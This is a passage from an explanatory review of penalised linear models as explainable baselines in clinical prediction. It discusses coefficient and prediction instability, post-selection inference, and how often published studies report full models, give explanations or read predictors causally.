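The lasso is only one possible baseline. Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*, compared seven penalties on patients with major depression who were starting drug treatment. They predicted 21 outcomes in five American databases, using about 30,000 to 72,000 candidate predictors. They fitted 840 models and tested each in the other four databases.

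The lasso and elastic net models ranked patients best, both where the researchers developed them and elsewhere. The lasso models had a median of 189 variables and the elastic net models 245, while the ridge models kept about 4,000 on average. Two methods that approximate a penalty on the number of predictors, iterative hard thresholding and broken adaptive ridge, had medians of 13 and 17. The area under the ROC curve differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points between the best and worst methods.

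Fridgeirsson and colleagues recommend the smaller models to anyone who values understanding, and a clinician can read 13 coefficients more easily than 189. In his slides on the study, Fridgeirsson says that the lasso is not a stable feature selector. The study did not test whether the same 13 variables would be selected again if the data changed, so they may be only one of many possible short lists.

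O'Shea, Tsoka and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Regression in Cancer Genomics*, compared coefficients across penalties, and their results for very short lists are discouraging. They used five gene-activity datasets, each with roughly 4,000 observations or more. Each observation was a person's blood sample in two datasets and a single cell in the other three. The cells came from 18 patients in one dataset and 11 in another. In each experiment, they used 500 randomly chosen genes to predict the activity of another gene. They fitted an ordinary regression to the whole dataset as a reference, then fitted penalised regressions to samples of 25, 75 or 150 observations and compared the coefficients. They ran 1,000 experiments for each sample size.

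Their main measure was the cosine of the angle between the two sets of coefficients, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all sample sizes, the median was 0.17 for the elastic net and 0.05 for the lasso. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, so even the better method recovered very little of the reference model. The elastic net kept a median of about 60 genes, and the lasso kept five. Models with a penalty only on the number of predictors usually contained no genes.

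The reference was itself an estimate, which O'Shea and colleagues call a noisy gold standard, and predicting one gene from others is different from predicting death. But many genomic studies have 75 or 150 patients and hundreds of candidate genes, and this experiment suggests that readers should give little weight to the individual genes in models fitted to such data.

### The penalty varies too

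Analysts choose λ by cross-validation on the patients used to fit the model, so a different sample gives a different λ and changes all the coefficients. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, measured the effect by simulation. They created populations of a million people with ten predictors and, in each of eight scenarios, drew 500 samples that met a published minimum size for developing a model.

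One measure of the models' performance was the calibration slope, the number by which a model's log-odds must be multiplied to match the outcomes in new patients, with the intercept also allowed to change. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the coefficients are too large overall. In the scenario where a fifth of people had the outcome and only five predictors mattered, ordinary regression had a median slope of 0.89, and 95% of its slopes fell between 0.73 and 1.12. The lasso's median was closer to 1, at 1.07, but its 95% range was wider, from 0.80 to 1.49. At a slope of 1.49, the coefficients would have to be about 50% larger to match the outcomes.

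Martin and colleagues then used records from 28,859 intensive care patients to predict death in hospital. With all the patients, the lasso's slope had a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.04. With a random sample of 2,590, the minimum recommended size, it was 0.83 to 1.12. Some analysts prefer the "one standard error" rule, which uses a stronger penalty than the best-performing one to get a simpler model. In the smaller sample, this rule raised the lasso's average slope to 1.40. An analyst who follows it to make a baseline easier to explain may therefore publish coefficients that are much too small.

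Repeating the cross-validation 100 times and averaging made λ less variable, but in the scenario above it hardly changed the range of slopes. The tuning method is also not the only source of variation in λ. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) simulated ridge regression with an "oracle" that used everyone's true risk to pick the best λ for each sample. The best λ still varied substantially between samples, though less between larger ones. According to Martin and colleagues, earlier simulations had also found that the estimated penalty tends to be too weak in the samples that need it most.

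### Different coefficients, similar risks

Unstable coefficients do not necessarily make predictions unstable. Suppose one surgical team publishes the familiar model, with standardised coefficients of 0.50 for age, −0.30 for pressure and 0.40 for creatinine. Another team's lasso keeps urea instead of creatinine. If the correlations between age, creatinine and urea are the same as before, the second model will have coefficients of about 0.59 for age (which now partly substitutes for creatinine), −0.30 for pressure and 0.29 for urea.

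Suppose the 80-year-old with a pressure of 110 and a creatinine two standard deviations above average also has an equally high urea. The first model gives a risk of 46% and the second 44%. The explanations differ more. In the first model the largest contribution is 0.80 from creatinine, and age contributes 0.75. In the second the largest is 0.89 from age, and urea contributes 0.58.

For about two thirds of patients, the models' log-odds differ by less than 0.23. A patient whose risk is 12% according to the first model would typically get between 10% and 15% from the second. The models differ more for patients with unusual combinations of values. If the 80-year-old's urea were average, the second model would give a risk of 31% instead of 44%, while the first would still give 46%. These differences would hardly affect overall accuracy because there are few such patients.

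Conversely, models with the same predictors can give the same patient very different risks. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, fitted an ordinary logistic regression with seven predictors to 300 heart attack patients, 21 of whom died within 30 days. They kept all seven predictors in every bootstrap refit, yet for a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.5, the refitted models' predictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

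### How stable the predictions are

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of prediction stability: the average risk in the population, the spread of risks, the average risk in a subgroup, and the risk of one individual. They illustrate them with a simulation in which half the population has the outcome, one predictor matters, and ten others are noise. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people and fitted a lasso to each. The average predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models, which is tolerable. But the estimates for one person whose true risk was about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

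With 385 people, the recommended minimum for this problem, the average risk and the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual risk estimates still varied greatly. Even with 5,000 people, the estimates for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1. A study can therefore meet the sample-size guidance and still produce unreliable risk estimates for individuals.

For real data, they used the same heart attack trial from which Riley and colleagues later drew their example of an uncertain risk. They measured how far, on average, a patient's risk under the bootstrap models was from the risk under the original model:

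| Model | Patients (deaths) | Candidate predictors | Average difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | 0.003 |
| Unpenalised regression | 300 (21) | 7 | 0.032 |
| Unpenalised regression | 752 (53) | 7 and 20 of pure noise | 0.038 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 7 and 20 of pure noise | 0.029 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.019 |
| Random forest | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.044 |

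The lasso did better than unpenalised regression on the same data, and far better than the random forest, which is a good argument for a penalised baseline in a small study. But the overall risk of death was only 0.07, so an average difference of 0.019 is not small, and predictions were less stable for patients at higher risk. Under the seven-predictor lasso, someone with an original predicted risk of 0.4 had predictions ranging from about 0.2 to 0.6.

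Predictions also change with the database. In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) used the same nine vaccine-related outcomes and seven databases, and tested each of 475 lasso models on the data used to develop the others. Changing the definition of the population or outcome barely affected how well a model ranked patients, but it changed individual risks. Changing the database made both unstable. Markus and colleagues had described performance in new databases as comparable overall, but they compared averages, which can hide large drops for particular models. Reps and colleagues did not recalibrate any model to its new setting, which might have corrected some of the error in the risks.

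Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, penalised unstable predictions instead of large coefficients. They fitted 200 models to bootstrap samples, then trained a final model with a penalty on the difference between its predictions and those of the bootstrap models. The average distance between a patient's prediction and the median of the bootstrap predictions fell from 0.059 to 0.019 in the heart attack data, from 0.088 to 0.057 in the Framingham heart study, and from 0.092 to 0.071 in a study of seriously ill hospital patients. Discrimination was about the same.

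Part of the improvement follows from the test's design, because the penalty pulls predictions towards the bootstrap models that the test uses as its standard. The models were also small neural networks, so the results do not show how well the method would work for regression. Still, the study shows that stable predictions can coexist with unstable explanations. Averaging the 200 bootstrap networks gave the most stable predictions, but the individual networks used the predictors differently. In one Framingham network, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors, while in some others they ranked at the bottom.

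Matijevic and Yau regard this as a drawback of averaging, and prefer their single model for that reason. The drawback is much smaller for linear models, because the average of 200 logistic regressions, taken on the log-odds scale, is itself a logistic regression whose coefficients are the averages of the 200 sets. A reader can calculate a patient's contributions from it in the usual way. If the 200 models are lassos, the drawback is a longer list of predictors, because a predictor that any one of them keeps will normally have a non-zero average.

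### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail after the lasso

Studies that report lasso coefficients often add confidence intervals by fitting an ordinary regression using only the predictors the lasso kept. These intervals are usually wrong because the formula assumes the analyst chose the predictors before seeing the data.

Suppose the ordinary estimate of a standardised coefficient has a standard error of 0.10, and the lasso drops the predictor unless the estimate is more than 0.20 from zero. With one predictor and the simple penalty for linear regression, this corresponds to λ = 0.4. A 95% confidence interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate, so it excludes zero whenever the lasso keeps the predictor. If the true coefficient is zero, the interval for a predictor that is kept therefore never contains the true value.

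Useless predictors survive about 4.6% of the time in this example. With 40 of them among the candidates, around two would appear in the final table, each with an interval that looks significant.

Predictors with a real effect have a milder version of the problem. If the true coefficient is 0.10, the lasso keeps the predictor about 16% of the time, when the estimate happens to be large. In those cases the ordinary estimate averages about 0.25, and the interval contains the true value 84% of the time. The lasso's own coefficient would be smaller because of shrinkage, but the usual standard errors do not apply to it either, since it is biased towards zero and often exactly zero.

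Riley and Collins describe an early demonstration of the same point for individual risks. Altman and Andersen repeated the whole stepwise selection process in bootstrap samples and got markedly wider intervals for patients' risks than those calculated from the original model alone.

Statisticians have several ways to get valid intervals for coefficients. The easiest to explain is to choose predictors with one half of the patients and estimate coefficients with the other. This halves the sample for both steps, and a different split may select different predictors. Selective inference uses all the data and adjusts for the predictor having been selected. In the example, an estimate of 0.25 has an ordinary p-value of 0.012. However, only estimates more than 0.20 from zero could have reached the table, and 27% of such estimates from a predictor with no effect would be at least as far from zero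 as 0.25, so the adjusted p-value is 0.27. A third method, the debiased lasso, adds back an estimate of what shrinkage removed and gives an interval for every candidate predictor, including those that the lasso dropped.

### Remedies and their costs

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses selection frequencies to choose the predictors. The analyst runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only predictors that it selects in, say, at least 80% of the runs. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that the lasso is equally likely to select any of the useless predictors, the expected number of false selections is at most

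q² / [(2t − 1) × K]

where q is the average number of predictors per run, t is the threshold and K is the number of candidates. With five predictors per run, a threshold of 0.8 and 50 candidates, the limit is 25 / (0.6 × 50), or 0.83.

Stability selection can miss important predictors that are correlated. In the four invented refits, every model contained either creatinine or urea, but each predictor appeared in only half of the models. With an 80% threshold, stability selection would drop both, suggesting that kidney function doesn't matter. Analysts can avoid this by defining groups of correlated predictors in advance and counting how often the lasso selects any member of a group. Markus and colleagues suggest trying stability selection on their databases, where thousands of overlapping codes would make this problem common.

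The elastic net, which tends to keep correlated predictors together, came closer than the lasso to the reference coefficients in the genomic experiment and predicted equally well in the health databases. Its models were longer, however, with a median of 245 variables against the lasso's 189, which makes them harder to read.

Bayesian methods express the penalty as a prior, a statement of which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data. Ridge corresponds to a normal distribution around zero, and the lasso to a more sharply peaked one. A full Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for every coefficient, and it can treat the strength of the penalty as uncertain too. If the effects of creatinine and urea are hard to separate, both ranges will be wide, so the reader can see that the split between them is unreliable. However, the analyst has to justify the prior, which matters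 most in small samples, and the analysis usually doesn't set any coefficients to exactly zero.

The evidence on Bayesian methods mostly concerns predictions. *Think before you shrink* (2023) divided an epidemiological study of 21,570 people into many subsets of 50 or 200 and compared different shrinkage methods with a benchmark. It argues that alternatives to the default penalties can improve accuracy, calibration and the coverage of prediction intervals. One alternative is to give an important variable, such as treatment, its own penalty. In a simulation where a separate penalty was unnecessary, using one reduced accuracy only slightly. In simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* found that a Bayesian selection method performed about as well as the elastic net. These two methods and ridge did best overall,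 while the two methods that generally selected the fewest predictors were the least accurate of the shrinkage methods.

Larger samples reduce every kind of random variation. In the heart attack data, going from 300 patients to 40,830 reduced the average difference in individual risk from 0.032 to 0.003. But more patients also let the lasso include more variables, and they do not remove differences between databases. Markus and colleagues often had up to two million patients per model, and the top-ten lists still depended on which database the patients came from. To claim that a predictor matters in general, a researcher has to refit the model in other databases and report whether the predictor is selected again with the same sign.

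## What reviews of published studies find

Readers need a model's published formula to refit it in another database or to work out how much each predictor contributes to a patient's prediction. Several groups of researchers have counted how many papers include the formula in samples of medical papers. Others have counted how many papers explain a model, and how many treat its coefficients as causal effects. Most of these reviews were not designed to study explainable baselines, so their figures depend heavily on which papers were included and what counted as a full model or an explanation.

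### What the reporting guidelines require

The usual standard is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis), a checklist that more than ten medical journals published in January 2015. Under item 15a, authors should present the full prediction model, including all the regression coefficients and the intercept or the baseline survival at a stated time, so that readers can calculate an individual's risk. Under item 15b, they should explain how to use the model.

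If a paper on the invented surgical lasso reported three odds ratios and no intercept, it would fail item 15a. A paper that reported the standardised coefficients and the intercept of −2.0, but no means or standard deviations, would be harder to judge. A reader could not apply the formula to a patient, but a reviewer who checked only for the parts the item lists could pass it.

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024, replaced the 2015 checklist. Under item 22, the counterpart to the old item 15a, authors should give details of the full model, for example as a formula, code, a software object or an application programming interface (API), which receives a patient's values and returns the risk. They should also state any restrictions on access. Collins and colleagues wanted one checklist for every kind of model, and most machine-learning models do not reduce to a simple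 equation.

For a lasso the new wording is looser, because a study could satisfy item 22 with an API and never print a coefficient. If the surgical team released only an online calculator, a determined reader could still recover the formula. Suppose entering the average patient gives a risk of 12%, and raising the age by ten years gives 18%. On the log-odds scale these are −1.99 and −1.52, so one year of age adds about 0.048, close to the true 0.05 despite rounding. Changing pressure and creatinine in the same way, one at a time, would give the rest of the formula. But this works only if the reader knows the model is a plain weighted sum, and few clinicians would think to try it.

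Item 12b now also mentions rescaling and standardisation among the steps authors should describe, so peer reviewers have a reason to ask for scaling constants missing from reports of penalised models.

No item in the checklist requires an explanation of a coefficient or of one patient's prediction, so a study could follow every item without working out how much each predictor contributed for any patient. The old item 15b has no direct successor. The nearest items cover how to handle poor or missing input data and how much expertise users need. Collins and colleagues' list of notable changes includes fairness, open science and patient involvement, but not explanation. They describe the items as minimum recommendations, so authors can report more.

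### How often papers give the full model

In *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, Heus, Damen and colleagues (2018) measured how completely prediction models were reported just before TRIPOD appeared. They searched the ten journals with the highest impact factors in each of 37 clinical fields and found 146 papers on prediction models from May 2014. All the models were regressions, because the researchers excluded neural networks, classification trees and other machine-learning methods. TRIPOD item 15a, which requires the full model, applied to 127 models, and the papers gave only 17% of them in full. Many of the rest lacked the intercept or baseline survival.

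This figure is the best available for ordinary regression models across medicine, but some of the 83% of papers may still have been useful to someone who wanted an explanation. A reader can calculate each predictor's contribution without the intercept, and Heus and colleagues do not report how many papers lacked only the intercept. In addition, 33 of the 127 models came from studies that asked whether a new predictor improves an existing model. Researchers who want to show that a blood test adds information may not be offering a formula for anyone to use.

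Other features of the review probably make reporting look better than it is. Heus and colleagues chose leading journals and expected reporting to be worse elsewhere. The models were also small, with a median of five predictors, so a full formula would usually have taken only a few lines.

A later survey of ten years of prognostic models in obstetric care found a higher rate. Of 111 studies that developed or extended a model, 49 (44%) presented it in full. Only 15 explained how to use it, and five fully described how it was built.

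TRIPOD seems to have had little immediate effect. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017, all from the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors. The share of development studies that gave the full model rose from 27% to 42%, but there were fewer than 30 such studies in each period, so the increase could easily be chance. Across all the TRIPOD items, reporting went from 74% to 76%, with a confidence interval for the change of −4 to 7 points. Papers that cited TRIPOD were no better reported than papers that did not. The researchers point out that even a clear improvement would not have shown that the checklist caused it, because other things changed over the same years.

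Their figures also show that more than half of the studies in each period gave only part of the final model, while 8% in the earlier period and 4% in the later gave no information about it. More than a third of the studies reported a web application, and over a quarter provided a simplified score or nomogram. Some authors may have regarded these tools as a substitute for the equation. The tools give a patient's risk, but a web application seldom shows how much each predictor contributed.

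The most recent review, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026), examined 53 studies that had developed a COVID-19 prognostic model and tested it both internally and on outside data. It assessed 31 studies of conventional regression against TRIPOD and 22 of machine learning against TRIPOD+AI. The conventional studies met 38.1% of the applicable items on average, and the machine-learning studies 28.4%.

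That gap is weak evidence that simpler models are better reported. The two checklists have different items, and the newest machine-learning study was published in 2023, so none of the 22 could have followed a guideline from 2024. On the full model alone, 4 of 31 conventional regression studies and 1 of 22 machine-learning studies met the standard, which is too few to show a difference (odds ratio 3.05, confidence interval 0.28 to 160). The low count among the regression studies is more striking, because all of them had validated their models on outside data. One reviewer did most of the scoring, after agreeing with a second on more than 90% of a sample. The reviewers also report that 42% of the studies made the final model "fully available", so the proportion that met the standard depends heavily on what counts as available.

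### The baselines that nobody counted

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, reviewed 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 and found that 6 of the 116 papers to which item 15a applied (5%) gave the full model. The 5% describes random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and similar models, which are the usual competitors of an explainable baseline. It is not a figure for linear models, because the researchers excluded studies that used only regression and did not count lasso, ridge or elastic net as machine learning.

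Dozens of the 152 papers fitted a regression beside the machine-learning model. But the reviewers assessed only the first machine-learning model in each paper's methods section, so their 5% figure does not cover whether those papers printed the baseline's coefficients. Heus and colleagues also missed such baselines, because they excluded machine-learning studies.

| Review | Models or studies counted | Gave the full model |
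|---|---|---|
| Heus and colleagues | 127 regression models, 37 clinical fields, 2014 | 17% |
| Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues | Development studies in seven general journals, 2012–2014 | 27% |
| Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues | The same journals, 2016–2017 | 42% |
| Survey of obstetric models | 111 studies over ten years | 44% |
| Partheniadis and colleagues | 31 conventional COVID-19 studies | 13% |
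| Partheniadis and colleagues | 22 machine-learning COVID-19 studies | 5% |
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 116 machine-learning studies, 2018–2019 | 5% |

The figures for regression run from 13% to 44%, partly because reviewers chose different journals and scored with different strictness. Reporting of baselines in comparison papers could be even worse, because those papers usually focus on the other model, but this is a guess that would need a count to confirm.

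The reviews by Heus and colleagues and by Partheniadis and colleagues also do not separate penalised regressions from ordinary ones. A study could therefore pass item 15a and still leave out information that the reader of a lasso needs, such as the list of dropped predictors.

### How often studies explain the model

Publishing a model's formula makes an explanation possible. Most reviews of explainable AI in medicine are a poor guide to how often researchers go on to give one, because they start with papers that already claim to explain something.

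*Explainable artificial intelligence models using real-world electronic health record data* (2020), an early review, covers papers from January 2009 to May 2019 that applied explainable AI to patient records. It found only 42, of which five used a post hoc method that works with any kind of model, according to *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* by Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024). The other 37 must have used either a method tied to one kind of model or something built into the model itself. A regression with printed coefficients would count as the latter. Like the review by Prentzas and colleagues, the 2020 review leaves out studies that never discuss explanation, so it cannot show what share of all studies explain their models.

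Caterson and colleagues' own review has stricter inclusion criteria. They call linear models "intrinsically interpretable" and describe their output as intuitively explainable to people, but they exclude any study whose only explanation is intrinsic. Of 3,220 publications they kept 76, and 63 of those used SHAP. The exclusion is reasonable for a review of post hoc methods, but it oddly means that a study would be left out if its analyst calculated a lasso's contributions by hand, even though it might be included if the same numbers came from SHAP.

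*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of 70 studies published between 2017 and 2025, has no category for linear models. It sorts all 70 studies into convolutional networks (28), recurrent networks (18), transformers (7) and tree-based models (17). Readers who rely on such reviews will learn a good deal about how researchers explain neural networks but almost nothing about how they explain logistic regression.

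A review of one disease is more useful here because it includes studies whether or not they explain their models. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 169 studies from 2021 to 2026 that used AI or machine learning to detect kidney disease or predict its course. Only 16 (9%) reported an explicit method of explanation or interpretation. Five used SHAP, two used SHAP with LIME, one used feature importance, and eight used what the reviewers call other interpretable approaches, which include nomograms and models that are interpretable by design.

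That last group makes it unclear how the reviewers treated a plain regression. Their lists show that 34 of the 169 studies fitted a logistic regression, usually among several other models. Only seven of the 34 are among the 16 studies with an explanation. The other 27 had a model that most surveys of explainable AI would call interpretable, but the reviewers recorded no method of explanation for them. So the reviewers did not credit a study just for fitting a regression, which seems right. But they did credit some studies for using an interpretable model, and it is hard to tell how these differ from the 27.

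The number of studies with an explanation depends heavily on what counts as one. If only SHAP, LIME and feature importance counted, 8 of the 169 studies (5%) would have an explanation. The published figure is 16 (9%). If every logistic regression counted as its own explanation, the total would be 43 (25%), even before adding the decision trees. The highest figure measures how many studies contained a model that could be explained, and the lower two come closer to measuring how many gave an explanation.

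Even the seven overlapping studies may not have explained their regressions. Two of them used SHAP, but they may have applied it to another model in the same paper. The review did not record whether studies printed their coefficients, so some of the 27 may have included a usable formula. Most of the sample also consists of classification exercises. Of the 169 studies, 122 detected disease that was already present, and 60 used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a copy of it. Such papers mostly compare accuracy, and a lower rate of explanation among them may not hold for models that a hospital intends to use.

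*Machine Learning–Based Asthma Attack Prediction Models From Routinely Collected Electronic Health Records* has a table with one column for whether each study's best model is transparent and another for how the study explained it. One study had an opaque model and no explanation, and others had opaque models explained with SHAP. This layout would also make it easy to spot a transparent model without an explanation. But the table covers only the best model from each study, so it would leave out a lasso that another model outperformed.

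### How often authors read predictors as causes

When authors do interpret the coefficients, they often go beyond what a prediction model can support. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies from January 2018, 30 from leading journals in each of six fields. They assessed whether each study's research question, statistical method, results and discussion belonged to prediction or to the search for causes. Forty-seven studies aimed at prediction, and 14 of these (30%) interpreted the predictors causally, often pointing out which ones could be changed and suggesting changing them to improve patients' prospects.

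The reviewers counted it as an error when a prediction study treated its odds ratios as effects, but not when it only reported them. The surgical team would have made this error if it had advised doctors to lower creatinine because creatinine had a positive coefficient.

One of their examples is a dementia risk score built from the Framingham Heart Study. The paper chose predictors by statistical significance and reported that the score ranked people moderately well, both normal steps in prediction. It then said that a higher body mass index had some protective effect and that the score could help people prevent or delay dementia. Ramspek and colleagues warn that readers might conclude that obesity is good for them. If early dementia causes weight loss, low weight would be a useful predictor even though gaining weight would not protect anyone.

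A second, milder example is a study of patients on dialysis that used stepwise selection to find predictors of heart attacks and similar events. It suggested that future studies should test whether markers of inflammation could be targets for treatment, which the reviewers also counted as a causal reading. Proposing a trial is a less serious mistake than advising patients, since the trial would show whether the idea was wrong. The 30% includes both kinds of mistake.

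The reviewers found no confusion between prediction and causation, in either direction, among the 30 studies from general medical journals. Across all 180 studies, 22% of the papers with this confusion listed an epidemiology department among the authors' affiliations, compared with 43% of the others. Confusion tended to be more common in journals with lower impact factors, so the rate in the wider literature is probably higher. The 30% figure comes from only 47 prediction studies, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points on either side. One person did most of the assessments and consulted a colleague on 15 studies.

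Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, applied an adapted version of the same questions to a narrower set of papers. They reviewed 40 studies that reported treatment outcomes for patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis and included HIV as a factor. Two reviewers assessed every paper independently. Thirty of the studies had a predictive aim, a predictive method or both. Of these, 15 interpreted the predictors causally and 19 recommended or proposed interventions to change them. Fourteen did both, so 20 of the 30 did at least one.

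These figures are higher than Ramspek and colleagues', but they measure something slightly different. Only 16 of the 40 papers had a research question that was clearly about prediction. Others were in the group of 30 because their authors had selected variables by p-value, a method suited to prediction, and three of those had set out to study causes. In these three, the causal reading was intended and the method was wrong. Many of the studies also looked for predictive factors without building a model to calculate anyone's risk. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate for published risk models, although it does show how readily clinical authors turn a regression table into advice.

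Romo and colleagues describe how this can go wrong on a large scale. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some predictive studies gave estimates that made smoking look protective against infection. Researchers and the public took these estimates as causal, which led to unproductive research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking. The coefficients may have described their datasets correctly, as the negative weight for asthma did in the pneumonia model.

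Newer explanation methods do not remove the temptation to interpret models causally. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 publications, nearly all of which used machine learning with SHAP or something similar, and found that most emphasised interpretation as a way to reason about causes, especially for COVID-19 when doctors knew little about the disease. Readers make the same inference. Ramspek and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 435 people at a blood transfusion conference, 60% of whom agreed with a causal interpretation of a stepwise prediction model.

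A causal reading of a prediction model can be correct, because some predictors are causes. Advice to stop smoking, for example, is right whatever the model shows. Ramspek and colleagues accept that confusing prediction with causal explanation does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. In their 14 studies and Romo and colleagues' 15, the analysis did not support the claim, but finding out how many of the claims were wrong would require evidence from outside the papers, such as trials.

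### What a published paper cannot reveal about its authors

All these reviewers worked from the text of papers, so they could not tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Heus and colleagues give the example of researchers who think nobody should use or validate their model and therefore decide not to print its coefficients. Under the scoring rules, that paper fails item 15a, as does one that omits the intercept by mistake. The reviewers kept the strict rule for consistency and accepted that it might lower the scores.

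A missing explanation is just as ambiguous. Among the 27 kidney studies with a logistic regression and no recorded method, some authors may have calculated contributions without publishing them, some may have thought the coefficients were explanation enough, and others may have fitted the regression only to get an accuracy figure. Suleiman and colleagues recorded missing information as "not reported" and did not guess.

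Romo and colleagues took the same approach to causal language and did not assume what authors had meant. In 17 of their 40 papers, they could not tell from the research question whether the aim was prediction or causation, usually because the authors wrote that they were looking for factors "associated" with the outcome, a word that fits both aims. Journals sometimes discourage causal language in observational research, so an author asking a causal question may have chosen the word to satisfy an editor.

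## Why the explanation is left out

Papers seldom give a reason for leaving a linear model unexplained, so readers have to infer it, mostly from the reported numbers and the model that was explained instead.

### A score to beat

Comparison studies use the linear model mainly to supply an accuracy figure. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that used routine clinical data to predict preterm birth, stillbirth or a baby that is small for its gestational age. Researchers built a logistic regression as a baseline in 57 of these studies and used SHAP in 23. The review counts the SHAP analyses as demonstrations of interpretability and the regressions only as comparators. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes logistic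 regression as the usual reference model for benchmarking.

The way researchers fit these regressions also suggests that they mainly wanted a score. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. It counted penalised regression, which 15 of the studies used, as logistic regression. Only seven studies investigated whether a continuous predictor had a curved relationship with the outcome, and 63 did not mention whether they had considered interactions between predictors. Some teams may have done this work without reporting it. But a team would have had less reason to check whether risk rises in a straight line with age if it only needed a number for comparison than if it meant to give the regression to clinicians.

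Of the 71 studies, 64 reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and 56 did not address calibration. Authors can report an AUC without examining the model's coefficients.

In *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections*, Giacobbe, Vena and Bassetti (2025) recall that odds ratios dominated the abstracts and results of older studies that predicted infections with logistic regression, so clinicians could judge whether each association was plausible. Their impression is that newer machine-learning studies put accuracy first, perhaps because explanations of opaque models are less reliable than odds ratios. They admit that no systematic review has confirmed this shift. Although there is strong evidence that baselines serve as comparators, the evidence that this role is why their explanations are left out is circumstantial.

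### How often the baseline loses

If complex models were much more accurate, authors would have an obvious reason to ignore the baseline. Christodoulou and colleagues found 282 comparisons of AUC in 58 of the studies they reviewed. They analysed the differences on the logit scale, because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 is harder to achieve than one from 0.60 to 0.62. Machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.25 on that scale, which would mean an AUC of 0.79 where regression had 0.75.

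The review also checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias, such as a flawed or unclear validation procedure, or different candidate predictors for the two methods. In the 137 comparisons with at least one such problem, machine learning's logit AUC was higher by 0.34 on average, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 against 0.75 for regression. In the 145 comparisons without any, the average difference was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If regression's AUC is 0.75, that interval corresponds to a machine-learning AUC between 0.71 and 0.78. The review left out images, signals and high-dimensional data such as gene measurements, where complex models may have more to offer.

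Several recent results for ordinary clinical records are similar. Zhang and colleagues compared the best machine-learning model with the best logistic regression in 48 studies that reported figures for both. The median gain in AUC was 0.01 for preterm birth, 0.01 for small babies and 0.02 for stillbirth, and only the gain for stillbirth was statistically significant. Pooling the preterm studies gave a larger gain of 0.03 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06), but the results varied enormously between studies. They also judged every study's evaluation to be at high risk of bias, which was associated with an advantage for machine learning in the 2019 review.

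*Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies, reports a pooled AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict whether removing a clot will fail to help a stroke patient. The regressions averaged 0.83 and the machine-learning models 0.81, though the machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* reports that, for patients who had had heart attacks, complex models did very well on the training data but scored 0.76 in validation, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression.

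Other reviews have found that machine learning predicts better. Khanum, Guddattu and colleagues (2026) found average AUCs of 0.85 for random forests and 0.75 for logistic regression in predicting outcomes after ischaemic stroke. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* reports that machine learning predicted better for every type of cancer except cervical, although the studies it reviewed did not consistently compare machine learning with conventional models. The difference can be large in single studies. In *Integrating inflammatory and coagulation biomarkers for surgical risk stratification*, a study of Crohn's disease, gradient boosting had a concordance index (the equivalent of the AUC for survival data) of 0.816, against 0.680 for an ordinary Cox regression.

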